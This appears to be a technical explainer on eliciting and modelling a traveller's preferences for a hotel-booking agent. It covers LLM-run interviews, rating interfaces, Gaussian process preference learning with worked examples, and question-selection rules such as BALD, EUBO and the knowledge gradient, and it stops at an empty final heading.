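Most of this research concerns free content, which people can consume on impulse. Paying €420 for a room takes more thought, so a traveller's bookings should reflect what they endorse better than a record of scrolling does. Clicks on a travel site are weaker evidence than bookings, because someone may spend ten minutes looking at a luxury hotel with no intention of staying there.

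### Interviews run by language models

Language models made it practical to interview every user. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called their version generative active task elicitation. They gave 388 people about five minutes each to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. OpenAI's GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and had others judge examples it had invented. A comparison group wrote a short description of their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

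The interviews did better than written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons that took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could have been due to chance. People found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and there was no sign in their later answers that being interviewed had changed their views. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the study is still useful because real people supplied both the preferences and the test.

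Later work trained models to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started with written profiles of people's taste in films. A large model sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty, which produced training examples that paired an incomplete profile with a good next question. A smaller model trained on these examples learned to ask about genre first, then directors, then details such as special effects.

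The trained model asked up to ten questions and rebuilt profiles that scored 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping words, compared with 0.4 before training. However, another language model played the user in these tests, looking up each answer in a fixed profile or reporting no preference if the profile had none. The tests therefore left out users who misremember, get bored or invent answers. The result shows that the questions extract an existing profile, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and the experiments with bets both suggest that real users often don't have one.

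Simulated users can also be inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences language models give depend on how the question is asked and which model answers it. It recommends checking these preferences against real people's judgements where possible.

An interview also has to produce something the agent can use. The system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) questions a user and then writes a numbered list of rules. In one session about food and drink, the user's answers included "Cold, always" and "Healthier when possible". The first is easy to apply, but the second leaves open how much taste or money the user would give up for a healthier snack. The language model also decides when to stop asking questions, and that decision is only as reliable as its ability to judge what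 information is missing.

Asking questions changes how the user behaves as well as what the agent knows. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the other half of the participants answered two multiple-choice questions before seeing each plan, and the plan followed their answers. These participants felt better understood than those who weren't asked questions, and they asked for changes to suit their taste on 11% of plans rather than 19%. But they also spent less time reviewing each plan (an average of 55 seconds rather than 81) and accepted more of the flawed plans (52% rather than 39%).

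Participants accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the error concerned a subject they had just discussed, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. In the smart-lock task, for instance, a person might say that they wanted to install the lock themselves, and receive a plan that let them do so but used a lock that would arrive after their deadline. The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal plan, but an agent that interviews its user will usually also tailor the plan to the answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the software should run extra checks on the parts of a plan it has asked about, since the user is likely to check them less.

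### How the answer screen changes the result

The buttons and sliders people use to give their opinions affect what a model learns, even when the question is the same. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) studied software that proposes results, collects a person's judgement and uses it to propose better ones. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in October 2026. In their experiment, 360 people tuned either the summary of a news article or the colours of a photograph, for up to 20 rounds per item.

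Each person used one of six screens. One had a slider for rating a single result, one offered a choice between two results, and one had a slider for each of several results. On the other three, people ranked the results. The first of these didn't allow ties, the second did, and the third also let people leave gaps to show how much better one result was than the next. All six screens had an "I don't know" option.

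Rating a single result was the weakest method. People using it needed more rounds than those choosing between two results, and took longer over each result. Ranking several results took longer per round than choosing between two, but gave the software more to learn from. When people summarising text had to rank without ties, they ticked "I don't know" more often than people who could declare a tie. Some of them presumably ticked it because they thought the results were equally good.

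Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with gaps. Their figures support this for photographs, where it beat each of the five alternatives on either people's ratings or the utility the software inferred from their rankings. For text, it had no clear advantage over the other rankings, and the simple choice between two had higher inferred utility. People were about equally satisfied with the ranking with gaps and the simple choice on both tasks. For an agent that needs a quick answer on a phone, "B or C?" is a sensible default, with buttons for "no difference" and "not sure". A ranked shortlist makes more sense if the agent can ask only once.

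### Signs that elicitation has failed

Contradictions are the easiest sign to detect. Suppose the traveller prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. The second answer requires w to be above 5 and the third requires it to be below 3.33, so no value fits both. Benavoli and Azzimonti list several possible causes, including random error, options too similar to tell apart, and conflicting aims, such as saving money and sleeping well. Repeating a question with the hotels in the opposite order can help distinguish these causes. If the traveller picks whichever hotel comes first, the answers show little about which hotel they prefer. If they stick to all three answers, the model is probably missing something, such as a good breakfast at Hotel A.

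Contradictions between methods are harder to spot because the agent may resolve them without telling anyone. Ellis and Huang found that when a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. Two agents given the same information about a traveller could therefore book different hotels, without the traveller or the developer having decided which evidence should count for more.

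A run of answers in the middle of the scale is another warning sign. A 5 out of 10 can mean that the hotel is average, that the traveller has no idea, or that they want the questions to stop. Ou and colleagues compared how often people left the slider at its midpoint with how often they ticked "I don't know". They found no significant difference, but the data were too weak to show that people treat the two as equivalent. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I don't know" are a simple precaution. They let the agent choose either hotel when the traveller likes both equally, and recognise when the traveller may need a map or a photograph to decide.

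Finally, people break their own rules. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and then accepted one ending in .edu. That person had probably forgotten about universities. A traveller who sets a limit of €150 and then books a €155 room beside the venue is harder to interpret. They may have meant "about €150", or the limit may be their employer's and they paid the extra €5 themselves. They may also have set the limit because they know they overspend on nice rooms, in which case the booking is what the limit was meant to prevent. The agent should ask why they went over before it raises the limit.

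## Fitting a preference model that reports its own uncertainty

Three comparisons placed w between 2.31 and 3.33, assuming the traveller trades money against walking at a constant rate and never answers by mistake. A Gaussian process needs neither assumption. It gives every hotel an estimated utility and a range of uncertainty, and each new answer adjusts both, even for hotels the traveller has never seen.

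*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) set out the method for pairwise comparisons that later researchers built on. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial gives an up-to-date account and extends the method to ties, rankings and choices from longer lists.

### A hidden utility and a kernel

Let f be the function that gives each hotel its utility for this traveller, so that f(A) is the utility of Hotel A. The agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions f, rather than assuming a formula for f. Under a Gaussian process prior, the utilities of any group of hotels follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities. The mean is usually zero for every hotel. The value zero is arbitrary because comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility would not change any of the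 answers.

The kernel k supplies the rest of the prior. k(A, A) is the variance of f(A), which measures how far the hotel's utility could plausibly lie from the average. k(A, B) is the covariance between the utilities of two hotels, which equals their correlation if all the variances are 1. In that case, a value near 1 means that if A suits the traveller, B almost certainly does too, while a value of 0 means that learning about A doesn't change what we expect of B.

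A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (2ℓᵢ²))

Here xᵢ is a hotel's value on feature i, such as price or walking time, and ℓᵢ is the feature's lengthscale. The lengthscale controls how much two hotels can differ on that feature before the model treats them as unrelated. With a price lengthscale of €40, two otherwise identical hotels have a kernel value of 0.97 if their prices differ by €10, and 0.01 if they differ by €120. A very long lengthscale makes the model ignore the feature.

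Software usually picks the lengthscales that make the answers it has already received most probable. This works poorly for a new user, who has given hardly any answers. *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, 2010) defines the kernel over the features of users and items together and learns its settings from earlier users, so that a new user would have to answer fewer questions. A hotel agent built this way could start with a reasonable guess about how much walking time matters to travellers, though the guess might be poor for a particular traveller.

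### From utilities to answers

The model also needs a rule that connects utilities to answers. Chu and Ghahramani assumed that a person compares slightly distorted versions of the two utilities. Each distortion is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the difference between the two utilities picks up noise with a variance of 2σ². The probability of the answer "A over B" is then

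P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this the probit likelihood. If the hotels are equally good, the traveller picks A half the time. If A is better by √2 σ, the traveller picks it 84% of the time, and if A is better by twice that amount, 98% of the time.

Mistakes are therefore most likely when the person values two options almost equally. The probit rule also lets the model handle circular answers, such as B over A, C over B and A over C. These answers would break the calculation if the model allowed no mistakes, but under the probit rule they are only improbable.

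Only the ratio between the utilities and σ matters, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) therefore fixes σ at 1 and lets the scale of f adjust. A utility gap of 1 between two hotels then measures how reliably the traveller would choose the better one, not how many euros they would pay for it.

Bayes' rule combines the two parts into a posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of each answer received so far. The agent should use this posterior when it predicts an answer or compares hotels.

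### One answer about three hotels

Suppose the kernel compares the listings' descriptions and photographs as well as the basic facts. Hotels A and C are small guesthouses on quiet streets, and B belongs to a large chain. The kernel gives 0.5 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C. Each hotel's utility has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance 2σ² is also 1. The agent shows the traveller hotels A and B, and the traveller picks A.

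Behind that answer is a noisy difference, D₁ = f(A) − f(B) + noise, and the traveller picks A when it is positive. Its variance is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2

where the final 1 is the noise. Now suppose the agent asks the same question again. The new noisy difference, D₂, has the same variance but its own noise. D₁ and D₂ share only the true difference f(A) − f(B), which has a variance of 1, so the correlation between them is r = 1/2.

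A little geometry turns r into a probability. Plot all the possible pairs of D₁ and D₂ as a cloud of points, which is tilted because the two are correlated. Stretching the plot across the narrow side of the cloud makes it round, so that every direction from the centre is equally likely. After the stretch, the region where both differences are positive is a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). A full circle is 2π, so the wedge holds a share of 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). The first answer has already come in, and its probability beforehand was 1/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives the probability that the second difference is positive too:

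P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 1/2, the arcsine is π/6, and P is exactly 2/3.

The same formula covers Hotel C, which the traveller has not seen. The noisy difference between C and B has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.2. Its covariance with D₁ is

k(A, C) − k(A, B) − k(B, C) + k(B, B) = 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.9

The correlation is 0.9 divided by the square root of 2 × 2.2, or 0.429, which gives a probability of about 0.64.

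| Next answer, after "A over B" | Covariance with D₁ | Correlation r | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| C over B | 0.9 | 0.429 | 0.64 |
| A over C | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.52 |

The kernel treats guesthouses A and C as very similar, so C gains nearly as much against B as A does. The answer provides almost no information about which of the two guesthouses the traveller would prefer.

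To judge which hotel is better, the agent should leave the noise out of the second difference. This raises the correlation to 1/√2 and makes the agent 75% sure that A suits this traveller better than B. It should be only 67% sure that the traveller would say so if asked again, because that answer would also be noisy.

With these numbers, the chance of a third "A over B" answer after two in a row is 3/4, and the chance of a fourth after three is 4/5. If the second answer is "B over A" instead, the chance that the next is "A over B" returns to 1/2, its value before any questions. But the variance of the true difference has fallen from 1 to about 0.45. The agent started with no idea which hotel was better, and it now has some evidence that they are about equally good. A model that stored only the percentage would lose that distinction, which matters when the agent decides whether another question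 is worthwhile.

Benavoli and Azzimonti show the same effect on a larger scale with a simulated person, Alice, who has three favourite room temperatures, for exercising, working and relaxing. After 19 comparisons between temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, the model reports high uncertainty about whether Alice prefers 18 or 20. After 40, it gives a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20, even though no question compared the two directly.

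### Why the posterior needs an approximation

The arcsine formula gives exact results after one answer, but no such formula exists once the agent has a dozen answers about overlapping hotels, because the posterior is no longer a normal distribution.

The difference between hotels A and B shows why. Before the person answers, its distribution is a symmetrical bell curve around zero. The probit rule multiplies that curve by an S-shaped one that is close to 0 for large negative differences and close to 1 for large positive ones, so the product is skewed.

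The mathematics is simpler when people give ratings. *Personalized Optimization with User's Feedback* (Simonetto, Dall'Anese and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process to learn a person's satisfaction from numerical scores with normally distributed noise. The posterior is then also a Gaussian process, and a short formula gives its mean and variance. But people often find it easier to say which of two hotels they prefer than to score each one consistently, so researchers have mostly accepted the harder mathematics of comparisons.

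Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which finds the highest point of the posterior and fits a normal distribution there, whose width is set by the peak's curvature. They proved that finding the peak is a convex problem, so the search can't end at a lower peak. Another method, expectation propagation, approximates the effect of each answer with a normal curve and adjusts these curves in turn until they stop changing. It is usually more accurate than the Laplace approximation but slower.

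The posterior also has an exact form, a skew Gaussian process, with extra parameters that describe how lopsided it is. Benavoli and Azzimonti draw many random samples of the utilities from it, 60,000 in one of the temperature examples, and count how often one option beats another. They recommend this over the usual approximations, which replace the lopsided distribution with a symmetrical one.

For the single answer "A over B", the three methods give these results:

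| Method | A has the higher utility | Same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Laplace approximation | 73.3% | 65.3% |
| Expectation propagation | 75.3% | 66.8% |

These errors are too small for a traveller to notice, but they grow when the model assumes that answers are almost always correct. In the extreme case, "A over B" rules out every negative difference, so the posterior is half a bell curve that starts abruptly at zero. Its peak is at zero, where the hotels are equally good, but its average is 0.8. A method that centres its estimate on the peak would badly understate what the agent had learned.

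### Gaussian processes and linear utilities

The earlier formula, u = −(p + w × m), is a linear utility, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. Economists have used such models for decades. They are a special case of the Gaussian process, because a kernel that multiplies the two hotels' values on each feature produces only linear functions. Choosing between the two models therefore means choosing a kernel.

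A linear utility has few unknowns, so a few answers can be enough to estimate it if the person's preferences fit the formula. The result is also easy to check, since a traveller can say whether €3 a minute sounds right. But a linear utility cannot represent a preference for a middle value, such as that of someone who likes a ten-minute walk in the morning and would be less happy with either two minutes or twenty.

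*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) tested this weakness with ten people who taught a robot to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it had no information about the targets' scores or positions. It demonstrated two shots at a time, and the person said which was better.

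Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods. The first used a Gaussian process with questions that the software picked as likely to be informative. The second picked questions the same way but used a linear model, and the third used a Gaussian process with random questions. The researchers then tested the models on five more random questions per person and had the robot play the shot that each model rated highest.

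| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Rating of the robot's shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear model did badly on the ratings because a linear function of speed and angle always peaks at an extreme. The robot therefore aimed at the edges of the course even when the person's favourite target was in the middle. The Gaussian process is more flexible, but it also needed well-chosen questions. With random questions, it predicted answers no better than the linear model did.

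The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers per method. The task also suited the Gaussian process, because a linear model cannot score the middle targets highest. In simulations where the true preferences were linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

Benavoli and Azzimonti compared the two kinds of model on real choices among trains, planes, buses and cars between Montreal and Toronto. They used 679 trips by people with the same income level who were travelling to or from a large city. A linear model of cost, travel time, waiting and access time, and frequency predicted 84% of held-out choices correctly. A model with a squared-exponential kernel predicted 90%. Both models pooled many travellers' choices, so the result doesn't show how well either would predict one person's choices from a dozen answers.

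For a new hotel user, it makes sense to add the two kernels. The linear part uses the first few answers to capture the broad trade-off between price and distance, and the flexible part can learn a preference for an intermediate price or distance if later answers suggest one.

### Newer versions of the model

Most recent work keeps the basic model and changes its inputs. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes pairwise Gaussian processes as the standard choice for finding a person's favourite option through comparisons, and it still uses the Laplace approximation. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines comparisons with measurements. A hotel agent could similarly combine a traveller's answers with the scores they gave past stays.

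*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) fits wearable robots to individual users. Users can say which of two settings they prefer or that the two are equal, and they also label single settings as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. Since an acceptable setting is presumably better than an unacceptable one, the software turns these labels into extra comparisons without asking more questions. The model gives these extra comparisons their own weights. In the hotel case, a traveller who calls one room unacceptable and four others acceptable has supplied four comparisons.

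The model can also account for circumstances. The exoskeleton work covers different operating contexts, and a hotel agent needs to do something similar, because a traveller with a heavy suitcase may dislike a walk that they would enjoy on holiday. Adding luggage to the kernel lets the model use answers from one kind of trip to learn about another without treating the trips as identical.

### How the model goes wrong

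#### A misleading kernel

After one answer, the model's predictions about other hotels come almost entirely from the kernel. The table shows the predicted chance of "C over B" after the answer "A over B" under the kernel from the example and two others that use only price and walking time. Both of those kernels count a difference of €40 or 12 minutes as one unit.

| Kernel | Chance of "C over B" |
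|---|---|
| Style of hotel as well as basic facts | 64% |
| Squared-exponential, price and walk only | 52% |
| Linear, price and walk only | 31% |

The linear kernel makes the opposite prediction because a traveller who picks A over B has accepted a longer walk to save money, and C has a shorter walk and a higher price than either. The agent would be wrong to rely on the style kernel if this traveller values a minute at €1, which makes C the worst of the three hotels, or on the linear kernel if the traveller loves guesthouses. The three kernels disagree most about C and B, so asking the traveller directly about those hotels would help show which kernel fits.

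With more answers, a bad kernel shows up as a pattern in the model's errors. The model might predict well among chain hotels and poorly among guesthouses, or keep overrating places with long walks. The best way to find such patterns is to compare the model's predictions with answers that the software held back during fitting.

#### Hotels unlike any in the questions

Far from the options in the questions, a squared-exponential model returns to its prior. Its uncertainty grows, as it should, but the prior mean of zero can produce absurd results. For example, suppose a €380 hotel is the same 12-minute walk away as B. After "A over B", the model with the squared-exponential kernel from the table gives the expensive hotel a 57% chance of beating B, because losing the comparison pushed B's estimate below zero while the expensive hotel's estimate stayed at zero.

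The kernel doesn't encode the fact that people prefer to pay less for the same thing, but a developer can add this with a prior mean that falls as the price rises. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention such rules, called monotonicity constraints, as a useful addition to their models.

A lengthscale that is too long causes the opposite problem. Suppose the software sets the lengthscale for price at €400 instead of €40. The kernel value between B and the €380 hotel is then 0.84. If the agent knew B's utility exactly, its variance for the expensive hotel would fall from 1 to 0.30, although the traveller had never answered a question about anything so expensive. The reported uncertainty is only as reliable as the lengthscale, and the agent can't learn how the traveller values a €380 hotel from a handful of answers about hotels between €110 and €180.

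#### Answers that share a cause

The basic model treats the noise in each answer as independent. That assumption fails if a traveller sees a flattering photograph of Hotel A and then compares A with five other hotels. The photograph affects all five answers, but the model counts them as five independent pieces of evidence.

Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this kind of shared noise with 80 comparisons among the room temperatures. The model that assumed independent noise fitted the noise as if it were Alice's taste and clearly understated its uncertainty. A version that attached the noise to each temperature, so that it could affect several answers at once, recovered the utility better. Asking the same question twice in one minute creates a similar problem. The traveller probably remembers the first answer, so the rise from 2/3 to 3/4 in the hotel example overstates what the agent learns from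 asking again.

A gap between a model's confidence and its results is a warning sign. If the model gives many answers a 90% chance and only 70% of them turn out to be correct, the answers probably share causes that the model leaves out, or the kernel is wrong.

#### Preferences that go in circles

People's choices can contradict each other without being mistakes. A traveller might consistently prefer hotel A to B on price, B to C on breakfast, and C to A on noise. A single hidden utility can't represent this cycle, because it always ranks the hotels in order. The fitted model can only treat the conflict as random error, so its predictions for those pairs move towards 50%.

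*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) questions the assumption that people's preferences always form a ranking. Its model learns a function of two options at once, so it can represent a stable cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Benavoli and Azzimonti accept that such models are possible but think that looking for the cause of a cycle is more informative and more accurate.

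Dropping the assumption that people rank their options makes predictions less accurate when they do. In a simulation about temperature and humidity, Benavoli and Azzimonti trained models on 130 comparisons and tested them on 60 more. The model with a single utility was right 95% of the time. An ordinary Gaussian process classifier and a small neural network, neither of which assumed a ranking, were right 86% and 85% of the time. The test favoured the single utility because the simulated person had one. Even a model that can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) needs some way to pick one option, because a hotel agent has to book a single hotel.

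#### Too many features and too much data

A hotel listing can have dozens of features, and each one adds a lengthscale to the model. Fifteen answers are too few to estimate 40 lengthscales, and with so many features almost every hotel looks unlike every other. An agent should start with a few features that plausibly matter.

The computing time for Chu and Ghahramani's method rises with the cube of the number of different options in the comparisons, so twice as many hotels take about eight times as long. The time is negligible with 20 hotels but becomes a serious problem with 20,000.

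Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, ran into these limits when they used simulated comparisons to search for the best point of a standard test function. Their Gaussian process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons with ten features, and it was infeasible with 50. Their alternative, a neural network with the Laplace approximation applied only to its last layer, completed all 4,000 comparisons with ten features and continued to improve with 50.

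The limit on comparisons matters mainly for models that pool many users, because no traveller will answer 650 questions about hotels. Approximations can help even with these models. Benavoli and Azzimonti fitted a Gaussian process to 2.68 million comparisons derived from 50 people's film ratings by summarising the data with 800 representative points. The model predicted 90% of the test comparisons correctly, compared with 71% for a standard recommender method.

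### Profiles written in words

A language model can keep a preference profile as text instead of numbers. After a few conversations, the traveller's profile might read: "Likes small, quiet hotels. Will walk 15 minutes to save money, except with luggage. Needs a desk." The model reads this alongside the listings and picks a hotel.

A text profile can include facts that nobody thought to turn into a feature. If the traveller mentions carrying a large poster, the profile can include it at once, while a Gaussian process can't use the fact until someone adds luggage to the kernel. The traveller can also read the profile and correct it. *DT-PBO* (2025) aims to make the preference model similarly readable by replacing the Gaussian process with a decision tree, a series of simple tests on an option's features.

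A preference such as "likes quiet hotels" could rest on one remark or on ten bookings, so its certainty is hard to judge. An agent could ask the language model how sure it is, but the percentage it gave would not come from a calculation that weighs each answer, and it might change with the wording of the question. A profile that software rewrites after every conversation may also give too much weight to the latest one, or drop an old exception without recording the change. An exact Gaussian process posterior, by contrast, is the same whatever order the answers arrive in.

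These are reasons to expect text to give worse estimates of uncertainty, but not worse choices. Written instructions did almost as well as past choices in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, and a well-informed language model with no answers from the traveller may easily choose better than a Gaussian process with three answers.

| | Linear utility | Gaussian process | Profile in words |
|---|---|---|---|
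| What it stores | A weight for each feature | Answers and a kernel | Sentences |
| Sweet spots and exceptions | Only if someone adds them as features | Learns them from enough answers | Yes, if the user mentions them |
| A new kind of fact | Needs a new feature | Needs a new feature | Goes straight in |
| Uncertainty | From a calculation, if the formula fits | From a calculation, if the kernel fits | No built-in measure |
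| How the user can check it | Read the weights | Look at predictions for real hotels | Read the text |

In a hotel agent, a language model can turn "I'll be carrying a big poster" into a luggage feature and score each listing for quietness. A Gaussian process can then estimate from the traveller's comparisons how much each feature matters. Firm requirements should still be separate rules. The language model's scores also need checking, because the Gaussian process treats them as facts. If a listing describes a hotel above a nightclub as quiet and the language model scores it that way, the Gaussian process's reported uncertainty won't include the chance that the listing is wrong.

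## Choosing the next question to ask

A traveller will answer only so many questions about hotels, so the agent should choose useful ones. In Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf experiment, a Gaussian process learned much more from questions chosen to be informative than from random ones. But there are several ways to measure how useful a question is, and the choice of measure can change which question the agent should ask.

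Suppose the agent has a long list of hotels and a favourite with an estimated utility of 1.0. It is considering three comparisons:

- Pair X is the favourite and its sister hotel next door, estimated at 0.9. The two are so alike that the agent is fairly sure how much they differ. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.2.
- Pair Y is the favourite and a houseboat, estimated at 0.6. The agent knows little about how this traveller feels about boats, and the standard deviation is 1.5.
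- Pair Z is two airport motels, both estimated at −2.0, also with a standard deviation of 1.5.

The answer noise is the same as before (2σ² = 1). Below, Δ is the difference between a pair's estimates and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

### Uncertainty about the answer

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The probability that the traveller picks the hotel with the higher estimate is Φ(Δ/√(s² + 1)), which is 54% for X, 59% for Y and 50% for Z. The rule therefore ranks Z first and Y last.

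An answer can be hard to predict because the agent knows little about the traveller, or because the traveller hardly cares which option they get. If the agent already knows that the traveller likes two hotels almost equally, most of the remaining uncertainty is noise in the traveller's answer, which no question can remove. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) tested the rule of asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict, using artificial data with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two categories. The rule did badly because it doesn't distinguish noise from lack of knowledge.

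### Information gain

Houlsby and colleagues proposed a rule that subtracts the noise. They called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer, if the utilities were known)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the traveller's utilities exactly. The result is largest when the agent can imagine several travellers who would each answer confidently but disagree with one another.

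For pair X, the information gain is 0.996 − 0.978, or about 0.02 bits. For pair Y, it is 0.978 − 0.558, or 0.42 bits. In Houlsby and colleagues' classification tests, every other method needed more data on average than BALD to reach the same accuracy. The closest method needed a median of only 1.4 more data points, but it took much more computing time.

Pair Z has the highest information gain, at 0.43 bits, but the agent isn't going to book either motel. BALD measures what the agent learns about the traveller's utilities in general, whether or not it affects a decision. This is useful when nobody knows yet what the agent will have to decide, but wasteful when the traveller needs one room in Vienna.

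### Expected utility of the best option

A rule for an agent that has to book something should favour questions about hotels it might book. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. It is the average utility the traveller would get by taking the better hotel of the pair. If the two utilities follow a joint normal distribution, there is an exact formula:

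EUBO(a, b) = E[max{f(a), f(b)}] = μ_b + Δ Φ(Δ/s) + s φ(Δ/s)

Here μ_a and μ_b are the estimates, Δ = μ_a − μ_b, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The better hotel is worth f(b) plus any amount by which f(a) exceeds f(b), and the last two terms are the average of that excess. The variance s² is the sum of the posterior variances of f(a) and f(b), minus twice their posterior covariance.

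For pair X:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.691 + 0.2 × 0.352 ≈ 1.04

For pair Y:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.605 + 1.5 × 0.385 ≈ 1.42

If the agent asked nothing, it would book its favourite, which has an expected utility of 1.0. Asking about pair X therefore gains about 0.04, and asking about pair Y gains about 0.42. The houseboat has a lower estimate than the sister hotel, but unlike the sister hotel, it could turn out to be much better than the favourite. Pair Z has an EUBO of −1.40, so this rule would never pick it here.

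### Knowledge gradient

EUBO assumes that the traveller always identifies the better hotel. The knowledge gradient allows for mistakes. It is the value of information of a single answer, or how much better the agent's final choice is expected to be if it hears that answer first:

KG(a, b) = P(a wins) × (best estimate if a wins) + P(b wins) × (best estimate if b wins) − (best estimate now)

Each "best estimate" covers every hotel on the list, because an answer about two hotels can change the estimates of others.

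In pair Y, there is a 59% chance that the traveller picks the favourite, and the agent then books it as planned. There is a 41% chance that the traveller picks the houseboat. That answer would move the estimated difference from 0.4 in the favourite's favour to 0.78 in the houseboat's, so the agent would switch. The question is therefore worth 41% of 0.78, or 0.32. In pair X, an answer in favour of the sister hotel would only reduce the favourite's lead from 0.10 to 0.07. The agent would book the favourite whatever the traveller said, so the question is worth nothing.

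| | Pair X | Pair Y | Pair Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utilities | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.6 | −2.0 and −2.0 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of the likelier answer | 54% | 59% | 50% |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| EUBO minus the favourite's 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.42 | −2.40 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the agent is equally unsure about both hotels in a pair and that an answer about them changes no other estimate. The two values of 0.42 for pair Y match only by coincidence, since one is in bits and the other in units of utility.

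### The next question about Vienna

The same calculations work for hotels A, B and C, using the kernel that treats A and C as similar guesthouses. Before any answers, all three hotels have an estimate of zero and every comparison is a 50–50 guess, so uncertainty about the answer is the same for all three pairs. EUBO is 0.44 for B and C, 0.40 for A and B, and 0.25 for A and C. Information gain and the knowledge gradient rank the pairs in the same order.

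Suppose the agent nevertheless starts with A and B, as in the earlier example, and the traveller picks A. With a normal approximation to the posterior, EUBO is now 0.51 for A and C, 0.41 for B and C, and 0.40 for asking about A and B again. Comparing the two guesthouses, A and C, is now the most useful question, although it was the least useful one to start with, because the first answer raised the estimates of both without separating them.

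### How EUBO and the knowledge gradient are related

Lin and colleagues proved that if people never answer by mistake, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. For any question with two possible answers, each answer would lead the agent to book a particular hotel. Asking the traveller to compare those two hotels directly is at least as good as asking the original question, because the traveller then picks the better one. The best question is therefore always a comparison between two hotels the agent might book. EUBO finds the best such pair without working out what the agent would believe after each answer.

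When people sometimes answer incorrectly, the two rules can lead to different questions, but Lin and colleagues also proved a limit on the resulting loss. At the noise level in this example, the question with the highest EUBO is worth at most 0.30 less than the best question would be worth if answers were always correct. The actual loss for pair Y is 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10.

Researchers long used EUBO as a substitute because the exact knowledge gradient seemed too hard to compute. The calculation needs the average of the lopsided posterior for every hotel. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* found a short formula for that average. If the traveller picks a, the noisy difference between a and b was positive, and statisticians already knew the mean of a normal quantity under such a condition. For any hotel x, the new estimate is

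μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov[f(x), f(a) − f(b)] / √(s² + 1), where τ = Δ/√(s² + 1)

A hotel's estimate rises if its utility tends to go up with the winner's lead. The formula is exact for the next answer, but the posterior it starts from is usually approximate. The paper also describes EUBO as a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when answers are noisy. If the choice is only between the two hotels in pair Y, that pair is a counterexample, because its EUBO is 1.42 and the expected utility after a noisy answer is 1.32.

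### How the rules did in tests

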